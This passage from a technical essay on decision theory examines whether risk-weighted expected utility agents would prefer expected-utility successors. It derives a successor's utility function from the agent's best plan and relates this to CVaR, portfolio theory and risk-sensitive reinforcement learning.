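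The September 2025 manuscript of the joint paper keeps the finding that the agent would prefer "a slightly different risk function", but omits these intervals and the comparison with expected utility. The more specific claim about r(p) = p² therefore rests on the draft's result for one probability and one distribution of payoffs.

Even taken at face value, the claim covers only successors with the agent's own utility function, so the only EU agent compared was the one that maximizes the expectation of u. In Pettigrew's earlier pair of problems, that successor came last, while an EU agent with different utilities tied for first. The 2023 calculation left out EU agents with different utilities, so it doesn't show whether one would do similarly well here.

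### A bet at an unknown price

One family of problems can be solved exactly. In Pettigrew's lecture *Choosing from a point of view* (2025), an agent can later buy a bet that pays £10 if a tennis player wins, but it doesn't yet know the price, which is uniformly distributed. Pettigrew states that an REU agent with any risk function other than r(p) = p will prefer to have a different rule make this decision, whatever the player's chance of winning.

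We can check this by measuring utility in units of £10, so that the bet pays 1 and the price lies between 0 and 1. Let w be the chance of winning. Buying the bet at price t yields 1 − t with chance w and −t otherwise, so its REU is r(w) − t. The unmodified agent therefore buys at any price below r(w). An EU successor with utility function u buys at any price below w.

Every plan worth considering has some highest price c at which it buys, because swapping a purchase at a high price for one at a low price can only improve the outcomes. Applying the REU formula to the whole range of outcomes gives

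V(c) = −c + ∫₀ᶜ r(1 − (1 − w)s) ds + (1 − c)·r(wc) + ∫₀ᶜ r(ws) ds.

The first two terms cover the possible losses, the third covers the step from zero up to the smallest possible win, and the last covers the rest of the wins. With r(p) = p², this becomes

V(c) = (w² + w − 1)·c² − (w² + 2w − 1)·c³/3.

The table gives the highest price each successor would pay, with the value of its plan in brackets.

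| Chance of winning | Best plan | Unmodified agent | EU successor with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (0) | 0.25 (−0.0169) | 0.50 (−0.0729) |
| 0.7 | 0.427 (0.0115) | 0.49 (0.0107) | 0.70 (−0.0087) |
| 0.8 | 0.710 (0.0739) | 0.64 (0.0719) | 0.80 (0.0700) |
| 0.9 | 0.882 (0.1841) | 0.81 (0.1806) | 0.90 (0.1839) |

When the player has an even chance, the agent would prefer a successor that never bets, even though the agent itself would buy the bet at any price below 0.25. Once it is offered such a price, it has a 1/2 chance of winning, which it squares to get a weight of 1/4, leaving 3/4 for losing. In advance, the plan of buying below 0.25 has only a 1/8 chance of ending in a win, because the price will usually be too high, and squaring reduces that to a weight of 1/64. The chance of ending in a loss is also 1/8, but this lowers the weight on avoiding a loss from 1 to 49/64, so losing gets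 a weight of 15/64. Losing therefore has 3 times the weight of winning when the agent is offered the bet, and 15 times when it evaluates the plan in advance.

If the player's chance of winning is higher, say 0.8, the agent instead wants a successor bolder than itself. The switch happens at w = √3 − 1, or about 0.732, where the best highest price is w² and the unmodified agent already follows the best plan. Pettigrew's statement is therefore slightly too strong, because an agent with r(p) = p² is content with itself at this one chance of winning, though it would prefer a different successor at every other chance strictly between 0 and 1.

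The table also shows that the agent would rather stay as it is than become an EU agent with u if the chance is below about 0.817, and would rather become that EU agent if the chance is higher. But it could also become an EU agent with a different utility function. When the chance is 0.8, an EU agent that counts losses 1.64 times as heavily as gains would pay up to 0.71, as the best plan requires. The agent prefers this successor to itself, and itself to the EU agent with u.

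In these results, the agent sometimes wants to be closer to risk-neutral and sometimes further from it. When the chance of winning is 0.3 and the price follows certain beta distributions, Pettigrew finds that an agent with an exponent of 2 prefers an exponent of 2.1, which is slightly further from neutral. But when he uses an S-shaped risk function, r(p) = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), with a chance of 0.2 and a uniformly distributed price, the agent wants to be closer to neutral. The shape of r matters, as well as how cautious it makes the agent.

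### Agents that endorse themselves

The clearest case of an REU agent that would rather stay as it is has r(p) = p³ and declines both bets on a tennis match, even though together they guarantee a gain. It values its current plan at 0. If it became an EU agent with utility function u, it would accept every bet, which would yield a sure gain of 1 in one series and either a gain of 4 or a loss of 2 in the other. The present agent values that prospect at −0.6875.

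Whether the agent would rather stay as it is depends on how risk-averse it is. An agent with r(p) = p² would also decline each bet on its own, since each has an REU of −0.25. But it would assign a value of 0.1875 to the plan of accepting the first bet and then accepting the second only if it is against the same player, so it wants to change. Agents stop wanting to change when the exponent rises above about 2.5, so more cautious agents accept being exploitable.

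Whether the agent would rather stay as it is also depends on what it can find out. If the p³ agent could tell from the start which series it was in, it would prefer a successor that accepted both bets in the first series and declined both in the second. That plan has an even chance of gaining 1 and no chance of a loss, so the agent values it at 0.125.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best, recommends itself for a different reason. If any state can occur with any problem, a plan's worst outcome is the lowest of the worst outcomes in the separate problems. Improving the worst outcome in one problem can't lower this minimum, so an agent that does as well as it can in each problem also does as well as it can overall. The EU sum has the same feature, which is why the proof works for EU. REU lacks it, even though REU is less extreme in its caution than maximin.

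This is a weak endorsement, however. Pettigrew considers problems with two options and payoffs between 0 and 1, including problems where both options could yield 0 in the same state. Every successor therefore has a worst outcome of 0, and maximin ranks them all equally. He strengthens the rule by also forbidding an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in some. The stronger rule still recommends itself. A successor that was better in this sense would have to choose, in some problem, an option that was better in the same sense than the agent's own choice, but the rule already forbids the agent from passing up such an option.

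Maximin violates independence, but it escapes the earlier argument because it also violates continuity. A maximin agent prefers X to Y if X has the better worst outcome. Mixing each with a sufficiently bad Z makes the agent indifferent between the resulting lotteries. A slight improvement to Y would then lead an agent that satisfies continuity to prefer the lottery with Y, but a maximin agent remains indifferent as long as Z still provides the worst outcome.

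Self-recommendation also doesn't protect an agent from exploitation. Suppose a maximin agent chooses between 1 for sure and a gamble that pays 3 if it rains and 0 otherwise, and then between 1 for sure and a gamble that pays 3 if it stays dry and 0 otherwise. It takes the sure option both times and ends up with 2, when the two gambles together would have guaranteed 3. A theory that permitted every option would also recommend itself. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that a theory is right, and Pettigrew doesn't claim that it does.

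### Can a self-undermining theory be correct?

He does claim that failing the test shows that a theory is wrong. The argument that Pettigrew and colleagues give can be set out in five steps:

1. Suppose a self-undermining theory is correct, so that the options it rules out are exactly the irrational ones.
2. For some probabilities over decision problems, the theory rules out choosing by its own rule.
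3. Given those probabilities, it is therefore irrational to choose by the rule of the correct theory.
4. But it can't be irrational to choose by the correct theory.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the theory isn't correct.

The fourth step has familiar exceptions. It could be irrational to use a correct theory if it took too long to apply, if one was likely to apply it badly, or if, as in Newcomb's problem, someone were going to reward people for using a different theory. None of these exceptions helps REU, because the agent ranks itself below another successor even when applying the rule takes no effort, always succeeds and has no effect on what problems arise. Pettigrew and colleagues compare REU to a consumer magazine that rates a rival magazine a best buy and itself unacceptable, an example from the philosopher David Lewis.

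A defender could reject the second step by saying that REU applies only to ordinary choices, not to choices between ways of choosing. But the two kinds of choice can have the same outcomes with the same probabilities. For example, choosing a proxy who will take the million has the same prospects as choosing A. Someone who applies REU to only one of these choices has to explain why they should be treated differently, and the usual defence of REU doesn't distinguish between them.

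The argument's dependence on expectations is a more serious worry for predicting what an agent will do than for judging whether a theory is true. An agent certain to face one particular problem always endorses itself, and agents with wider expectations sometimes do, so whether an actual agent has a motive to rewrite itself depends on its probabilities. The five steps concern the truth of a theory, so they need just one set of expectations under which the agent would not endorse itself. If evidence could lead an agent to those expectations, a correct theory should be able to cope with them.

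The fourth step is harder to defend than it looks. The agent judges its future choices at two times, with different information, and in the tree for A and B the two judgements conflict. The earlier judgement implies that the agent shouldn't plan to gamble, or appoint someone who will. But it makes gambling irrational at the later time only if it still has authority then. An EU agent never has to settle this because its two judgements agree. Someone who thinks that only present prospects matter can accept that a rational agent would bind itself against a later choice that would also be rational.

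On this view, good planning and good choosing really do conflict for the REU agent, which is odd but not contradictory. Pettigrew and colleagues consider the conflict itself an objection to the theory, because neither a change in the agent's desires nor a mistake in updating its beliefs explains it.

A resolute agent avoids the conflict by sticking to its earlier judgement. At the later choice it doesn't follow the rule "maximize REU from here", so its rule doesn't forbid what it does, and the second step fails. Pettigrew lists this as one reply open to defenders of REU. For an agent that can rewrite itself, this means becoming a resolute copy instead of staying unmodified.

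### What staying unmodified costs

An agent that stays as it is but foresees its own behaviour will pay for commitment, as the sophisticated agent did in the tree for A and B, and will sometimes pay just to have an opportunity removed. When the tennis player has an even chance of winning, the agent with r(p) = p² values its own future behaviour at −0.0169 and never betting at 0, so for a £10 bet it would pay up to 17p in advance to keep the seller away. It would also pay up to 56p to avoid becoming an EU agent with u, because that successor would buy the bet at prices the present agent likes even less.

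Free information can have the same effect as an unwanted opportunity. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an EU agent never expects to do worse by receiving free information before it chooses, provided it will update its probabilities in the standard way. His proof has the same structure as the one showing that EU recommends itself. The value of learning first is a sum over what the agent might learn, and in each case it can still choose what it would have chosen without the information.

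An REU agent can expect to do worse by accepting information. Suppose it has to choose between A and B, and someone offers to tell it first whether the draw has landed in the 89% column, where both options pay one million. Without the information, it takes A, which is worth 1. If it learned that the draw was outside that column, it would face the later choice in the tree, where it gambles. Accepting the information therefore gives it B overall, and it would pay up to 0.0099 not to be told.

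Full information would remove the problem. If the agent could learn exactly which column the draw had landed in, it would take B in the 10% column and A in the 1% column. It would then be sure of at least a million and have a 10% chance of five million, which is worth 1.01. So it would pay up to 0.01 to learn the exact column, and almost as much to avoid learning only whether the draw had landed in the 89% column. A resolute copy can accept either the full or the partial information, because it would plan to take A if it heard only that the draw had missed the 89% column.

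In investment the same conflict arises continuously, because the probabilities of gains and losses change whenever prices move. *Consistent Investment of Sophisticated Rank-Dependent Utility Agents in Continuous Time* (Hu, Jin and Zhou, 2020) studies an investor that evaluates final wealth by rank-dependent utility, the economists' counterpart of REU. The investor can trade at every moment and knows that it will later depart from any plan it makes now, but it can't commit itself. It looks for a strategy that it won't want to abandon at any later time. A strategy passes the test if, at each moment, the investor would gain nothing by changing its investments over a very short interval and leaving the rest of the strategy alone.

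Under certain conditions on the market, the utility function and the probability weights, the investor behaves like an EU investor in a different market. Its target final wealth has the form that Robert Merton derived for an EU investor in 1969, but with the market price of risk (the extra return assets offer per unit of volatility) multiplied by a scaling factor. Hu and colleagues show that this factor can vary over time and depends on the market and the probability weights, but not on the utility function. If the factor is below 1, the investor takes less risk, as if risk were rewarded less than it is.

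In this case, the agent comes to resemble an EU agent without rewriting itself, sometimes closely. With exponential utility, for which the amount invested in risky assets doesn't depend on wealth, an investor with a constant factor of one half makes the same trades as an EU investor who is twice as risk-averse.

If the factor varies over time, however, the investor does worse by its own standards than it could. Under exponential utility, its final wealth is normally distributed, and for a given initial sum and spread of results, average wealth is highest when the factor is constant. The uncommitted investor could therefore have had a higher average with the same spread, which would raise every percentile of its final wealth. No EU investor that prefers more money to less would choose this strategy, and neither would the investor itself if it could commit to a plan at the start.

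## How to calculate the successor's utility function

So far, we have found EU successors that carry out an REU agent's best plan, such as the one with utility min(x, 9), by trial and error. For a risk-averse agent, meaning one with a convex risk function r, we can calculate a utility function that is certain to work. We start with the plan the agent ranks best and F*, the distribution over outcomes that this plan produces.

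### What an extra percentage point is worth

For an REU agent, the value of an extra percentage point depends on the starting probability, as in the Allais choices. But once the agent has settled on a plan, it knows its chance of doing better than any given outcome x. This chance is 1 − F*(x), where F*(x) is the probability of getting x or less. The agent can then work out what a small increase in that chance would be worth, and give its successor a utility function based on those values.

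The values come from r′, the slope of the risk function. If the agent's chance of doing better than x is P, a small increase of ε in that chance raises r(P) by about r′(P)·ε. The target utility function φ should therefore satisfy

slope of φ at x = r′(1 − F*(x)) × slope of u at x.

φ multiplies each small gain in u at x by r′(p), where p is the agent's chance of doing better than x under the plan. If r(p) = p², the multiplier is 2p. Gains near the bottom of the range, which the plan is almost certain to exceed, then count nearly double, and gains near the top count for almost nothing. If r(p) = p, the multiplier is always 1 and φ is just u.

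Because r is convex, the multiplier can only fall as x rises. The caution that was in the risk function now appears as diminishing returns in the utility function.

The ideas behind this formula are decades old. Experiments had shown that people systematically violate independence, and *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (Machina, 1982) examined what this meant for the large literature built on expected utility. Machina's approach covers agents whose V(F) changes smoothly with the probabilities. *Local utility functions* (Bardsley, 1993) explains that such an agent evaluates small changes to a gamble approximately as an EU agent would, using a "local utility function" that depends on the starting gamble.

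Chew, Karni and Safra (1987) studied the rank-dependent form of this idea in *Risk aversion in the theory of expected utility with rank dependent probabilities*. Their rule applies a function g to the chance of doing no better than x, whereas REU applies r to the chance of doing better than x. The two rules are equivalent if g(q) = 1 − r(1 − q), so a convex r corresponds to a concave g. Chew, Karni and Safra show that one agent is more risk-averse than another exactly when its utility function and its g are both concave transforms of the other agent's. The slope of φ, the local utility function at F*, is the product of the contributions of these two functions.

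A local utility function is only an approximation, however, and Bardsley notes that it changes when the risk changes a lot. A successor choosing between a safe stock and a risky one may be choosing between very different distributions. The convexity of r shows that φ can still be trusted for such large changes.

### Why the successor carries out the best plan

List every outcome that any plan could produce, from the worst, x₀, to the best, xₘ. For the step from xᵢ₋₁ to xᵢ, let Δᵢ be the gain in u, let Pᵢ be the chance that a given plan yields xᵢ or better, and let P*ᵢ be the same chance under the best plan. The REU formula gives

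V(F) = u(x₀) + r(P₁)·Δ₁ + … + r(Pₘ)·Δₘ.

Over the same step, φ rises by r′(P*ᵢ)·Δᵢ. If E(F) stands for the expectation of φ under F, then

E(F) = φ(x₀) + r′(P*₁)·P₁·Δ₁ + … + r′(P*ₘ)·Pₘ·Δₘ.

A convex curve never falls below any of its tangents. If we draw the tangent to r at P*ᵢ, this means that

r(Pᵢ) ≥ r(P*ᵢ) + r′(P*ᵢ)·(Pᵢ − P*ᵢ).

Multiplying by Δᵢ and adding up the steps gives

V(F) ≥ V(F*) + E(F) − E(F*).

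Since V(F*) and E(F*) are fixed numbers, the right-hand side is a constant plus the expectation of φ under F. The two sides are equal when F is F*.

Suppose an EU successor with utility function φ follows a plan with distribution G. It maximizes the expectation of φ, so E(G) is at least as high as E(F*), and the inequality implies that V(G) is at least as high as V(F*). No plan has a higher value than V(F*), so V(G) = V(F*). The successor therefore follows a plan that the original agent ranks best, however the successor breaks ties. Like any EU agent, it can do this by picking the option with the highest expected φ in whichever problem arises, without comparing complete plans.

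If r is strictly convex, as p² is, ties matter even less, because every plan the successor might follow has the distribution F*. V(G) can equal V(F*) only if r touches its tangent at every step, which requires Pᵢ = P*ᵢ for every i.

The proof assumes that r has a finite slope everywhere. If r has a kink, any slope between those on its two sides works. The proof also relies on r being convex. A concave r lies below its tangents, which reverses the inequality, so the proof doesn't apply to risk-seeking agents.

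### The formula at work

In the two problems from *Self-recommending decision theories*, the best plan is (b, b′), which yields 2, 7, 8 or 9 with equal probability. The agent is certain to get at least 2, so below 2 the slope of φ is 2. Between 2 and 7 its chance of doing better is 3/4 and the slope is 1.5. The slope is 1 between 7 and 8, 0.5 between 8 and 9, and 0 above 9. If we set φ(0) = 0, the payoffs in the two problems have these utilities:

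| Payoff | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 4 | 5.5 | 7 | 10 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 13 | 13 |

The two states are equally likely, so we can compare options by adding their utilities. In the first problem, a offers payoffs of 3 and 6, for a total utility of 15.5, while b offers 2 and 8, for a total utility of 16.5. In the second, a′ offers 4 and 19, for a total utility of 20, while b′ offers 7 and 9, for a total utility of 24.5. The successor picks b and b′, as it should.

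The successor and the original agent disagree about the order of the other plans. The expectation of φ is 9.125 for (b, a′) and 8.875 for (a, a′), but the original agent ranks (a, a′) slightly higher. The inequality guarantees only that they agree about which plan is best. The disagreement makes no difference as long as the successor is free to pick the best option in each problem.

The same agent can end up with very different utility functions, depending on which decision tree it expects to face. If it is certain to face the tree for A and B, its best plan always yields one million. The slope of φ relative to u is then r′(1) = 2 between nothing and one million, and r′(0) = 0 between one million and five million. The successor therefore values five million no more than one million, so it refuses to gamble. In the tree for C and D, the best plan is to gamble, which gives a 10% chance of five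 million and the same chance of at least one million. The slope relative to u is then r′(0.10) = 0.2 over both intervals, so φ is one-fifth of u and an agent that expects this tree can keep its own utility function.

The formula also works when the outcomes form a continuous range. An example is the bet at an unknown price with an 80% chance of winning, with utility measured in units of £10 as before. The best plan is to buy at any price below 0.71. Under this plan, the chance of coming out ahead is 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.568, so φ has a slope of about 1.14 between zero and the smallest possible win, 0.29. For losses, the slope ranges from about 1.72 to 2. At a price of exactly 0.71, the bet either wins 0.29, where φ is 0.33, or loses 0.71, where φ is −1.32. The expected value of φ is 0.8 × 0.33 − 0.2 × 1.32, which is zero to two decimal places. An EU successor with this φ would therefore stop buying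 at the price where the original agent wants it to stop.

### Agents that care about their worst outcomes

The formula is especially simple for an agent that judges a plan by the average of its worst outcomes. In finance, the average over the worst share α of outcomes is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. With α = 0.05, the agent considers only the worst 5% of cases. Its risk function is zero up to 1 − α and then rises linearly to 1. This function isn't strictly increasing, so it falls just outside Buchak's theory, but it is convex, as the proof requires.

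This risk function has only two slopes, 0 and 1/α. Let s be the highest outcome in the worst share α of outcomes under the best plan. The slope of φ is 1/α times the slope of u below s, and zero above it. If we measure outcomes in units of u, we can drop the constant factor 1/α and write φ(x) = min(x, s). An EU successor with this utility function values every gain up to s but is indifferent to gains above it.

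An agent facing Pettigrew's two problems might instead judge each plan by the average of the worst two of its four possible outcomes. The worst two are 2 and 7 for (b, b′) and 3 and 6 for (a, b′), so both plans average 4.5 and tie for first. If we take s = 7 from (b, b′), the successor assigns a total utility of 9 to both a and b, and strictly prefers b′ to a′. However the successor breaks the tie, it will follow one of the best plans.

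If the agent instead looks at the worst three-quarters, (b, b′) is the only best plan and s can be anywhere between 8 and 9. Setting s to 9 gives the utility function min(x, 9), which also worked for the agent with r(p) = p². So two agents with different attitudes to risk can adopt the same successor.

The link between CVaR and this utility function is well known. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, take the following formula from work that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

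CVaR = the highest value, over all s, of s + (1/α) × the expectation of min(x − s, 0).

For any fixed s, this expression ranks plans in the same order as the expectation of min(x, s). The agent can therefore find its best plan and its target utility function by trying different values of s. For each one, it works out what an EU agent with utility min(x, s) would do, and it keeps the s for which the whole expression is highest.

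### Agents that trade off mean and variance

The same method works for some agents outside REU. Suppose an agent values a plan at its mean outcome minus λ times its variance, where λ is a positive number that measures its dislike of variation. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the average squared distance from any other point is larger. If m* is the mean of the best plan, then for every plan

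V(F) ≥ the expectation under F of x − λ(x − m*)²,

and the two sides are equal for the best plan. By the same reasoning as before, the agent can adopt φ(x) = x − λ(x − m*)², a quadratic utility function.

With λ = 0.05, the best plan for Pettigrew's two problems is again (b, b′), whose mean is 6.5. The successor assigns a total utility of 8.875 to b and 8.375 to a, and 15.675 to b′ and 14.875 to a′, so it chooses b and b′, as the plan requires.

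However, this successor's utility function peaks at 16.5 and then falls, so the successor would rather have 16.5 for certain than 19 for certain. The original agent would take the 19, because both payoffs have zero variance and 19 is larger. The successor's preference does no harm in the two problems it expects to face, but it could in an unforeseen one. An REU agent's φ never slopes downward, though it can be flat at the top.

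### When some utility function explains the choices

Economists have studied the same question in reverse. They observe someone's choices and ask whether an EU agent with some utility function would have made the same ones. If so, they say that expected utility rationalizes the choices.

Border (1992), in *Revealed preference, stochastic dominance, and the expected utility hypothesis*, proved that a rule for choosing is either consistent with expected utility or dominated in advance for some probabilities over the problems it might face. A rule is dominated if another rule would give a better distribution over outcomes. Gustafsson's fair coin, where an agent with the Allais preferences pays a charge for nothing, is an example. Since an REU agent never ranks a dominated plan best, Border's theorem makes it less surprising that an EU successor can often carry out the REU agent's best plan.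 But the theorem as stated doesn't determine which utility function the successor should have.

*Rationalizing Investors Choice* (Bernard, Chen and Vanduffel, 2013) gives an explicit utility function for investors. In its model, an investor with a fixed budget buys a payoff for each possible state of the market at some future date. A pound paid out in some states costs more than a pound paid out in others, even after allowing for how likely the states are. The only assumption about the investor is that it prefers payoffs with better distributions, which is true of an REU agent whatever the shape of r.

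Their argument is easiest to follow with a finite number of equally likely states:

1. The investor must receive the least in the states where a pound costs the most. Otherwise, it could swap the payoffs of two states, keep the same distribution, and have money left over.
2. An EU investor with diminishing returns buys more in each state until the utility of an extra pound there is proportional to its price.
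3. We can therefore choose a utility function whose slope at each payoff equals the price of a pound in the state where the investor receives that payoff. An EU investor with this utility function would buy the same portfolio.

With finitely many states, many utility functions have the required slopes. Bernard and colleagues show that if the states form a continuum and their prices are continuously distributed, only one concave utility function has those slopes, apart from versions of it multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant.

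This gives us an independent check on φ. Bernard and colleagues consider an investor who follows Yaari's dual theory, which is REU with utility linear in money, and has the risk function r(p) = p^γ with γ greater than 1. In a standard model of the stock market, as He and Zhou had already shown, the best portfolio for this investor pays a fixed sum B in the cheaper states and nothing in the others. The utility function that rationalizes this portfolio rises in a straight line from 0 to B and is flat above B. Our formula gives the same shape. The chance of getting more than x is the same for every x between 0 and B, so φ has a constant slope there, and the chance is zero above B, so φ is flat.

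The investment result needs a rich market, but not a convex r. Bernard and colleagues give a counterexample with only two states, which have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The investor's rule depends only on a single percentile of the distribution, and its best portfolio pays 0 in the first state and 4/3 in the second. For the same money, the investor could have had 4/3 in the first state and 8/9 in the second. If a payoff of 0 has utility 0 and a payoff of 4/3 has utility 1, any concave utility function gives 8/9 a utility of at least 2/3. The alternative then has an expected utility of at least 7/9, compared with 2/3 for the chosen portfolio, so no EU investor with a concave utility function would make the same choice. The counterexample doesn't affect the tangent argument, because a rule that depends only on a single percentile corresponds to a step-shaped r, which isn't convex.

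Bernard and colleagues don't think their result is a reason to abandon the alternatives to expected utility, because theorists developed those alternatives mainly to compare gambles, not to select portfolios. The same caution applies to φ, because it reproduces the agent's best plan but not all of its preferences.

### Finding the plan and the utility function together

The agent must already know its best plan to use the formula for φ. If it starts from a worse plan, the formula can produce a utility function that favours that plan. For example, the unmodified agent in Pettigrew's two problems follows (a, a′), which yields 3, 4, 6 or 19. Under the utility function calculated from this distribution, a totals 15.5 and b totals 14.5, while a′ totals 23.5 and b′ totals 21. An EU successor with this utility function would therefore choose a and a′ again. The same is true of all four plans, in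 that a successor whose utility function was calculated from any one of them would choose that plan. An agent that applied the formula to the plan it already intended to follow would wrongly conclude that it had nothing to gain by changing.

Researchers in reinforcement learning face this difficulty when they try to build systems that avoid risk. A reinforcement learning system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. It usually aims for the highest expected return, where the return is the total reward it collects, often with later rewards discounted. To make the system risk-averse, researchers can instead use a static risk measure, which scores the whole distribution of returns as seen from the start. A policy is then a plan, and the static risk measure plays the role of V(F). Spectral risk measures, a common family, average the percentiles of the distribution and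 give more weight to the worse ones. This is the same as REU with a convex r and a utility function linear in the return.

The usual way to find a good policy is dynamic programming, which works backwards and picks the best action at each step. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) examines when this works. One condition is that if a policy does at least as well as another from every starting point, it must also do at least as well when the starting point is random. The paper proves that if an objective violates this condition, choosing the best action at each step leads to a worse overall result in some problems. REU violates it, as the reversal in the tree for A and B shows. Every expected utility satisfies it, so dynamic programming works again once V is replaced with the expectation of φ.

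The successor has to remember how much reward it has already collected, because φ applies to the final total and so the value of the next reward depends on the total so far. Ávila Pires and colleagues call this running total the stock, and credit Bäuerle and Ott with introducing it in 2011 for maximizing CVaR. The stock is easier to track than a resolute copy's plan because it depends only on what has actually happened.

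For CVaR, the search for s is manageable because s is a single number. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that if the values tried are spaced ε apart and the policy is within ε of the best for every starting stock, the resulting CVaR is within 4ε of the highest possible. The range searched still has to suit the problem. Changing the starting stock changes the system's goal without retraining it. They used this to make a single trained system reach various specific scores in the video game Pong.

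Other spectral risk measures are harder, because the unknown is a function instead of a number. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes*, split the task into two problems. The inner problem is to find the best policy for a given function, which they show is an ordinary decision problem once each state includes the running total. The outer problem is to find the best function. They prove that a best function exists, give an algorithm that approximates it, and apply the method to an insurance company that buys reinsurance to reduce its cost of capital.

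Moghimi and Ku use a faster method. Their algorithm, QR-SRM, alternates between two steps:

1. Take the distribution of returns under the current policy and calculate a utility function from it.
2. Find the policy that maximizes the expectation of that utility function, and return to the first step.

The utility function in the first step is φ for an agent whose own utility is linear in the return. Moghimi and Ku write it as a weighted average of functions of the CVaR type, and differentiating their expression gives a slope of r′(1 − F(x)). They use the same kind of inequality that we used above to prove that the score never falls from one round to the next, but they don't claim that the algorithm finds the best policy. In Pettigrew's two problems, an exact version of the algorithm would keep the plan it started with. Moghimi and Ku say that a complete search is possible in theory but would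 take too much computation to be practical.

The resulting policy can also be described as that of an agent whose attitude to risk changes as events unfold. In the paper's example, the agent initially puts a weight of 70% on the average of its worst 40% of outcomes and 30% on the average of its worst 80%. After one step it is in one of two states. In the first, which is more likely to lead to the lowest return, it uses the averages of its worst 50% and worst 87%. In the second, it uses the averages of its worst 25% and worst 70%. The weights change as well. The description in terms of φ is simpler because the successor has the same utility function in both states, with a slope of 2.125 for total returns up to 6, 0.375 between 6 and 9, and zero above 9.

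One objective that Moghimi and Ku tested is equivalent to REU with r(p) = p². The task was to trade a simulated asset whose price tends to return to its average. The table shows the mean return and REU of three systems.

| System | Mean return | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| QR-SRM, trained on this REU | 1.01 | 0.46 |
| QR-SRM, trained on the mean | 1.43 | 0.43 |
| Standard risk-neutral method | 1.40 | 0.21 |

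The first system has more than twice the REU of the standard method, but most of that gap remains when QR-SRM is trained on the mean, so the change of utility function can't explain most of it. The two versions of QR-SRM differ by only 0.03, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.02 across training runs. A version trained on an equal mix of the mean and the average of the worst 20% scored slightly higher on this REU, at 0.48, so the algorithm may not have found the best policy for the objective it was given.

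The same experiment included systems that apply CVaR afresh at every step, much as an unmodified agent would. When the objective was the average of the worst half of returns, they scored 0.14, while QR-SRM scored 0.27. When it was the average of the worst fifth, they scored −0.17, slightly better than QR-SRM's −0.21. In theory, committing to a plan from the start should never do worse, so the second result probably reflects imperfect learning.

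The flat part of φ may be one source of imperfect learning. A system with utility min(x, s) gains no utility from improving outcomes already above s, so it may never discover policies that would also improve its worst outcomes. Moghimi and Ku suggest that this happened in their hardest test, a simulated lunar landing in gusty wind. Training on the average of the worst fifth of outcomes gave a score of −13.5 on that measure, while training on an equal mix of that average and the overall mean gave −2.9. The standard deviations were about 15 and 21, so the difference could be due to chance.

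## Why the target utility function is not unique

The formula for φ gives one utility function for each best plan, but an EU successor could carry out the same plan with many other functions. The best plan can also change while the agent's u and r stay the same, because it depends on which decisions the agent expects to face, when it rewrites itself, and what other risks it faces. Knowing u and r is therefore not enough to work out which utility function the agent would adopt.

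### The choice of scale

As with any utility function, multiplying φ by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change how it ranks gambles, even ones nobody foresaw. In the tree for C and D, the formula gave one-fifth of u, so a successor with that function behaves the same as one with u.

Only the relative sizes of gains in φ affect a successor's choices, so comparing the absolute sizes of gains across two targets can mislead us. According to the formula, the first million adds 2 to φ in the tree for A and B and 0.2 in the tree for C and D. This doesn't mean that the second successor would care a tenth as much about the first million.

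The scale of u is arbitrary in the same way, but the agent gets the same successor whichever scale it uses, because adding a constant to u leaves its slope unchanged and doubling u doubles φ.

### Many functions for one plan

In the two problems from *Self-recommending decision theories*, the best plan is (b, b′). The two states are equally likely, so an EU successor carries out this plan if its utility function meets two conditions:

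φ(8) − φ(6) > φ(3) − φ(2)

φ(7) + φ(9) > φ(4) + φ(19)

The first condition makes the agent choose b, and the second makes it choose b′. Any function that meets both conditions is a target utility function. The conditions involve only eight payoffs, so they do not constrain the utility of other payoffs, such as 5 or 12.

The function min(x, 9) meets both conditions, and so does min(x, s) for any cap s above 7 and below 12. So does a function that assigns a utility of 1 to payoffs of 7 and 8 and 0 to everything else. A successor with this function picks b for the chance of 8 and b′ for the chance of 7, as planned, even though it would give up a certain 19 to get 7. V(F) doesn't rule out this successor, because V(F) depends only on what happens in the problems the present agent foresees. If the present agent worried about unforeseen problems, it could sensibly add a requirement that its successor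 prefer higher payoffs.

Some ordinary utility functions fail. The square root of x leads the successor to pick b but also a′, −1/x leads it to pick b′ but also a, and the logarithm of x gets both choices wrong. All three belong to the family that economists use for constant relative risk aversion. No member of that family works, because any that makes the successor cautious enough to choose b′ makes it too cautious to choose b. Exponential utility, 1 − e^(−kx), works only if k is between about 0.152 and 0.155. An agent that considered only successors from a convenient family could easily miss the ones it wants.

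Each further problem the agent foresees can rule out more functions, but even a continuous range of problems can leave many possible. For the bet at an unknown price with an 80% chance of winning, the formula gives a φ that curves over losses. A function made of two straight lines, which counts losses 1.64 times as heavily as gains, gives the same highest price of 0.71. Bernard and colleagues could narrow the choice to a single concave function because their investor can trade off payoffs between any two states of the market.

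### Which decisions the agent expects

The trees that Pettigrew and colleagues build on the Allais choices require incompatible utility functions. In both trees, the successor may have to choose between one million for certain and a 10/11 chance of five million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the choice depends on the ratio of the utility of five million to that of one million. The successor takes the million if the ratio is below 1.1 and gambles if it is above. The best plan in the tree for A and B is to take the million, so the ratio must be below 1.1, and the formula gives 1. In the tree for C and D, the best plan is to gamble, so the ratio must be above 1.1, and the formula gives 2. At exactly 1.1 the successor is indifferent and would have to break the tie differently in the two trees.

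The agent may not know which tree it will face. Let q be the probability it assigns to facing the tree for A and B. As with the even chance of either Allais pair, the best plan is to gamble in both trees if q is below a threshold of about 0.444 and to take the million in both if q is above it. When q is below that threshold, the overall chance of five million is 0.10 and the overall chance of at least one million is 0.10 + 0.89q, so the formula gives a ratio of 1 + 0.10/(0.10 + 0.89q).

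| Probability of the tree for A and B | What the successor must do | Ratios that work | Ratio from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gamble | Above 1.1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | Gamble | Above 1.1 | 1.36 |
| 0.44 | Gamble | Above 1.1 | 1.20 |
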